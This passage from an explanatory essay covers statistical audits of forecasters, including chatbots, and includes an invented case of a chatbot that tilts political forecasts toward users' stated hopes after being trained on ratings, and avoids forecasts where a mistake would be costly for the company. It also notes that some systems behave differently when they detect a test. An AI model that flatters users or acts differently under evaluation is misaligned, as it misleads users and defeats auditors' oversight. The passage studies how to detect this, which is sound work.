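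q(k) / σ(k)

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens. Take a yes-or-no event with a 70% chance, and suppose the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Under the Brier score, small changes in the forecast affect the score less when the event happens than when it doesn't, in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. The targets for yes and no are then in the ratio

(0.7/0.3) : (0.3/0.7) = 5.44 : 1

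The training therefore pushes the model towards 84%. As its forecasts rise, the same calculation gives a higher target, so the forecasts keep moving towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the method can also make a model underconfident, but in the experiments it made the forecasts too extreme.

An auditor who found this overconfidence might conclude that the developer had rewarded bold forecasts to impress users, even though the developer had used a proper scoring rule throughout. Good calibration is also weak evidence that a developer's objective was accuracy. A company that only wanted to keep its subscribers would still train for calibration if subscribers checked its record and cancelled when the record was poor.

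### Checks that don't need outcomes

Some errors can be detected before an event happens because the model's forecasts contradict each other. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bettor relying on its forecasts should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each that returns $1 if that candidate wins. Both tickets together would cost $1.20 and return at most $1. Daniel Paleka and co-authors built a set of tests based on this principle in 2024 and found that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

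Checking whether a model's probabilities add up to 100% can help reveal its objective if the experimenter also varies which candidate the user supports. Suppose a model gives the first of two candidates a 60% chance when the user supports the first, and the second a 55% chance when the user supports the second. The two forecasts add up to 115%, so at least one must be too high, whoever wins. If the excess disappears when users state no preference, the model was probably adjusting its forecasts to their hopes.

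The wording of the questions can produce contradictions too. In the moral stories, Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should answer yes to exactly one, but pressure from users shifted models towards answering no to whichever question they were asked. If an auditor had asked only whether the action was wrong, the extra "no" answers would have looked like leniency.

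Consistency checks miss any distortion that is the same for everyone. The Weather Channel's exaggerated forecasts of a 20% chance of rain would have passed a consistency check as long as the company also gave an 80% chance of a dry day.

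## An audit design with a worked example

Each of these tests can miss some distortions, so an auditor needs several, chosen so that one is likely to detect what another misses. The procedure below suits any system that publishes probabilities, including a bookmaker, a weather service or a chatbot.

### The procedure

1. **State the rival objectives and what each one predicts.** The auditor should do this before seeing the data, and should also fix the groups, the instruments and the smallest distortion that would matter. An auditor who chose the instruments afterwards could steer the result, as the simulations by Schmidt and colleagues suggest.
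2. **Test calibration in groups that differ in audience appeal.** Poor forecasting skill should cause errors on dull subjects as well as popular ones.
3. **Obtain data on reactions**, such as bets, ratings or return visits.
4. **Vary the audience and keep the question the same.**
5. **Test whether outputs follow news or reactions.**
6. **Compare the system with one that forecasts the same events under different incentives.**
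7. **Look for dated changes in incentives**, such as a new training reward or the arrival of advertising, and measure the outputs before and after.

In the second step, an auditor who divides forecasts into many groups will find a large error in one of them by chance. The largest local error that Dmochowski found in baseball prices was 5.8 percentage points, but a perfectly calibrated bookmaker would have shown an error at least that large about half the time. The right comparison for the largest observed error is the largest error that chance would produce across all the groups.

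### How much data each test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

n = (2.8 × s / g)²

independent items, where s is the standard deviation of the measurement from one item to the next.

In the earlier example of a shading bookmaker, favourites covered 48% of the time and attracted 55% of the money. A favourite either covers or doesn't, so s is 50 percentage points, and telling 48% from 50% takes (2.8 × 50/2)² = 4,900 games, or about 19 NFL seasons of 256 games each. For the favourite's share of the money, Levitt's standard error implies that s is only about 14 points. Telling 55% from 50% takes (2.8 × 14/5)², or about 60 games, which the NFL plays in four weeks.

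The auditor could use those 60 games to rule out a balanced book, but not to distinguish shading from accurate pricing, because an accurate spread would also have left most of the money on the favourite. If the auditor knew that an accurate spread would put 60% of the money on the favourite, the same 60 games would also be enough to distinguish 55% from 60%. But to know that, the auditor would need evidence of how bettors respond to price changes.

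With a chatbot, the auditor can generate much of the data. Suppose two users with opposite hopes ask for the same forecast, and the auditor wants to detect an average difference of 2 points between their answers. Repeated answers to one user vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true effect of the users' hopes varies between questions with a standard deviation of 11. If each user asks r times, the standard deviation of the measured difference is

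s = √(11² + 2 × 10²/r)

The auditor needs about 630 questions if each user asks each question once, 280 if each asks it ten times and 240 if each asks it a hundred times. Beyond about ten repetitions, adding questions improves precision far more than adding runs. Treating every run as a separate item would also exaggerate the precision, as it would with Levitt's contest picks.

### An invented case: a chatbot that forecasts politics

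This example and its figures are invented. In a country with two main parties, a company runs a chatbot that gives probabilities for public events, such as whether a bill will pass or a party will win a by-election. An auditor wants to know whether the chatbot tells people what they hope to hear. The auditor chooses 600 yes-or-no questions, each with a fixed rule for deciding the answer. For each question, one outcome would please the government's supporters and the other would please the opposition's. Before collecting any forecasts, the auditor writes down these predictions.

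| Test | Accuracy | Audience response | Exposure management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, users with opposite hopes | Same forecast | Each user gets a higher chance of the outcome they want | Same forecast |
| Calibration | No bias | Popular outcomes too high, mainly on subjects users care about | Vague forecasts or refusals where a mistake would be costly |
| Changes between versions | Follow news | Follow news and ratings | Follow news, complaints and legal threats |
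| After user ratings enter the training reward | No change | Bigger difference between users | No change |

**Calibration.** The auditor starts with accounts that reveal no political views and uses a survey to find out which outcome most of the chatbot's users want. On the 300 questions users care about most, the chatbot gives the popular outcome an average chance of 54%, and it happens 49% of the time. On the other 300, the figures are 50% and 49%. The chatbot therefore overestimates the popular outcome's chance by 4 points more on the questions users care about most, as expected under an audience-response objective. But the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.8 to 10.8 points, and narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 28,000 questions.

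**Users with opposite hopes.** Next, the auditor asks the same 600 questions from accounts that say they hope for the government's preferred outcome and from accounts that say they hope for the opposite, ten times each. The chatbot's forecasts of the government's preferred outcome are 4.0 points higher on average for the first group than for the second, with an interval of 3.0 to 5.0. Its forecasts for neutral accounts lie halfway between, so on average the chatbot moves its forecasts about 2.0 points towards what the user hopes for.

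Some of this gap may be a reaction to the mention of an outcome, regardless of who wants it. The auditor repeats the test with "my colleague hopes" in place of "I hope" and finds a gap of 1.0 point. Subtracting that from the original gap leaves 3.0 points between the two kinds of user, or 1.5 points per user (interval 0.9 to 2.1).

**Reactions.** The company hands over the results of two old A/B tests, experiments in which it gave randomly chosen users a different version of the chatbot. One version happened to move forecasts 5 points towards users' hopes, and the share of answers that users approved of rose by 2.0 percentage points. Another moved them 15 points, and approval rose by 3.0. If d is the distortion in points, the simplest curve through these results is

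gain in approval = 0.5d − 0.02d²

which peaks at 12.5 points. A chatbot built only to win approval should therefore distort forecasts by about 12.5 points, much as a newspaper with no aim but profit should choose the slant its readers like best. The measured distortion is about 2. The peak is a rough estimate, because the test versions may also have been friendlier in tone and a curve with two free coefficients will fit two results perfectly. Still, it would have to be wrong by a factor of about six for this chatbot to be maximising approval.

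**News or ratings.** The company releases a new version every month. On 200 questions that stay open from one version to the next, the auditor compares changes in the neutral forecasts with changes in prediction-market prices and with the previous month's ratings. When the market moves 10 points, the forecasts move about 8. When the dislike rate for a forecast is 10 points higher among people who want the outcome than among those who don't, the next forecast rises by only 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.9. Ratings of a forecast have little effect on later forecasts of the same event. Training on ratings could still have made the model more inclined to agree with people in general, and this test would not detect that.

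**A system with other incentives.** Another company sells a forecasting model to insurers, who pay for accuracy. The chatbot's neutral forecasts of popular outcomes are 1.2 points higher than this model's on subjects that users care about and 0.4 points higher on other subjects. The difference is 0.8 points, with an interval of −0.6 to 2.2. This interval is about a fifth as wide as the one from the calibration test because both systems forecast the same events, so luck in how those events turn out doesn't affect the comparison.

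The company began using ratings as a training reward on 1 March. In February, the auditor had run the opposite-hopes test on 600 other questions and found a gap of 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 after the change. Over the same months the gap for the insurers' model rose from 1.1 to 1.3, so the chatbot's gap grew by 2.2 points more, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.1. This supports the explanation that ratings caused much of the distortion, though the March update may have included other changes. An auditor who began in April would have needed access to the old version and questions about events that were still undecided, since a model with web access can look up past results.

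In a separate test, the chatbot refuses to forecast 41 of 60 prosecutions of named politicians but only 3 of 60 other court rulings that the insurers' model rates as equally uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the company is managing its exposure, although it might also want to avoid prejudicing trials. The other results apply only to questions the chatbot answers.

### Reporting a bound

A bound on the chatbot's bias towards its users is more useful than a verdict on whether it is biased, because the verdict depends heavily on sample size. The estimate of 1.5 points from 600 questions is clearly above zero. With 60 questions, the same distortion would probably not have reached statistical significance, and the auditor might have declared the chatbot unbiased. Dmochowski's limit of 3.7 points on shading in baseball is an example of such a bound.

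In this example, the auditor can report that the chatbot shifts forecasts towards a user's stated hopes by at most 2.5 points on average, including the part of the shift that also appears when the hopes are a colleague's. It may also shift everyone's forecasts towards popular outcomes by up to 2.2 points, if the insurers' model is free of that distortion. These limits add up to 4.7 points, so someone hoping for a popular outcome with a true chance of 50% might be told almost 55%.

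This limit applies to the average. If the effect of hopes varies between questions as much as the sample-size calculation assumed, the gap between the two kinds of user will exceed 20 points on about 7% of questions. The auditor should also publish how much the gap varies between questions and look at what the questions with gaps above 20 points have in common.

A regulator that wants a decision has to choose who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law allows 3 points of distortion. If the regulator presumes that the company complies, the auditor must show that the distortion exceeds 3 points, and can't do so with these data. If the regulator presumes a violation, the company must show that the distortion is below 3 points,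 and can't do so either, because the upper limit is 4.7.

The choice also affects how much data the auditor gets. Cen and Alur note that a company that benefits from the presumption has no incentive to disclose anything that could overturn it. Under the opposite presumption, the company would want to release more records to lower the limit. They also warn that a test can reject its starting hypothesis but never confirm it, so failing to find distortion doesn't prove that a system has none.

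### What could mislead the auditor

Errors in training data can look like an audience-response objective. If supporters of popular causes write more online, a model may learn to overrate those causes without anyone having rewarded it for pleasing users. The calibration test would then lead an auditor to the wrong explanation. The comparison with the insurers' model could miss the error altogether, because two models that learned from the same articles may share it. Testing a copy of the chatbot from before the company trained it on ratings would help with both problems.

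Some personalisation is legitimate. The answer to "Will my taxes go up?" depends on where the user lives, so the auditor used public events with fixed rules. The auditor also had each account express a hope rather than a belief, because a belief may be evidence about the outcome. Even a hope can be evidence, depending on who expresses it. A legislator who says "I hope this bill passes" will probably vote for it.

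A mixed objective can distort forecasts with very little effect on their accuracy. Suppose the company's reward combines the Brier score with the approval curve above. If a ten-point rise in approval counted as much as a 0.007 improvement in the Brier score, that would be enough to produce a distortion of 1.5 points. The distortion would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.0002, so a ranking of chatbots by accuracy would not reveal it, and the company's staff might not know about it.

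Pooling records of real conversations can mislead the auditor, as pooling did in Dmochowski's baseball data. Suppose the chatbot gives everyone the same forecasts, with the government's side having an 80% chance on a typical bill and a 35% chance in a typical by-election. The government's supporters ask about bills 80% of the time, and the opposition's supporters do so 40% of the time.

| User | Average forecast on bills | Average forecast on by-elections | Average over all questions |
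|---|---|---|---|
| Government supporter | 80% | 35% | 71% |
| Opposition supporter | 80% | 35% | 53% |

The combined figures suggest that the chatbot flatters the government's supporters by 18 points, when it treats both groups identically.

Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test, so the auditor should make the test accounts resemble real users and check the results against real conversations where possible.

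### Whether asking questions is enough

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access, which means sending a system inputs and reading its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

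In one of their examples, which is close to the invented case, an auditor worries that a chatbot answers liberals and conservatives differently. The auditor can find examples of equal treatment by querying the chatbot, but the next question might be an exception. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could train a classifier to detect which kind of user is speaking. If no classifier could detect this, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently.

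The argument will often fail, because a model that has just read "I hope the government wins" almost certainly retains some trace of it, and finding that trace wouldn't show that the model uses it to flatter anyone. The method is more promising for users who never mention politics but whose views a model might infer from earlier conversations.

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the system people use. Two models trained on the same data with the same reward can still behave differently, so an auditor who read the company's training documents but never queried the chatbot couldn't tell how large the distortion was. Cen and Alur agree, though, that queries can't reveal what developers intended.

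Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower. Outsiders could have found that the feed favoured angry posts, but they would have needed the weights to find out why.

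The two positions are compatible if the auditor treats the size of a distortion and its cause as separate questions. In the invented case, queries were enough to measure the average effect of users' hopes. The evidence about the cause came from the A/B tests and the date when ratings became part of the reward. Casper and colleagues would class access to both as "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and internal evaluations. Access to the model's weights would have added less, which fits the weak results of internal tools in the hidden-behaviour experiments described earlier.

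Companies worry that such access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe a way to reduce that risk. The auditor writes an analysis using mock data and a mock model, and the company runs it on the real ones. This method would suit ratings and usage records, but the auditor would have to either trust the company to run the analysis honestly or find a third party to supervise it.

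### Access that auditors can demand

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets some researchers obtain reaction data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers who want non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

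The research must also concern a systemic risk to the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one. The listed risks include harm to elections and civic discourse, so a study of distorted election forecasts would probably qualify, though one of distorted rain forecasts would be much harder to justify.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request: what individual users saw and how they responded, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests, and logs of changes to moderation systems. An auditor could use these for the third, fifth and seventh steps of the procedure. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request, though they can justify stricter security.

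ChatGPT will soon come under these rules. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such decision about an AI chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the obligations begin in January 2027 and clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether they also cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, so a researcher who asked for ratings of forecasts might receive them only for answers that used a search.

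The process has been slow so far. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application and can extend that deadline. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, when the application portal opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of seven criteria. The Commission was still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first approved requests. Some researchers now have access. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites.

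Researchers outside universities, including those at non-profits, have a separate right to data already public on these services. They could use this right to collect posts and rankings on a large scale, but companies have resisted. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* describes the Commission's findings that X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, set low limits on how much data researchers could collect and banned them from scraping the site. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

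The EU's AI Act provides deeper access, but only to the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may use these powers to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, but a two-point shift towards users' hopes might not be serious enough to prompt an investigation.

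Neither law gives auditors access to a bookmaker's ledger.
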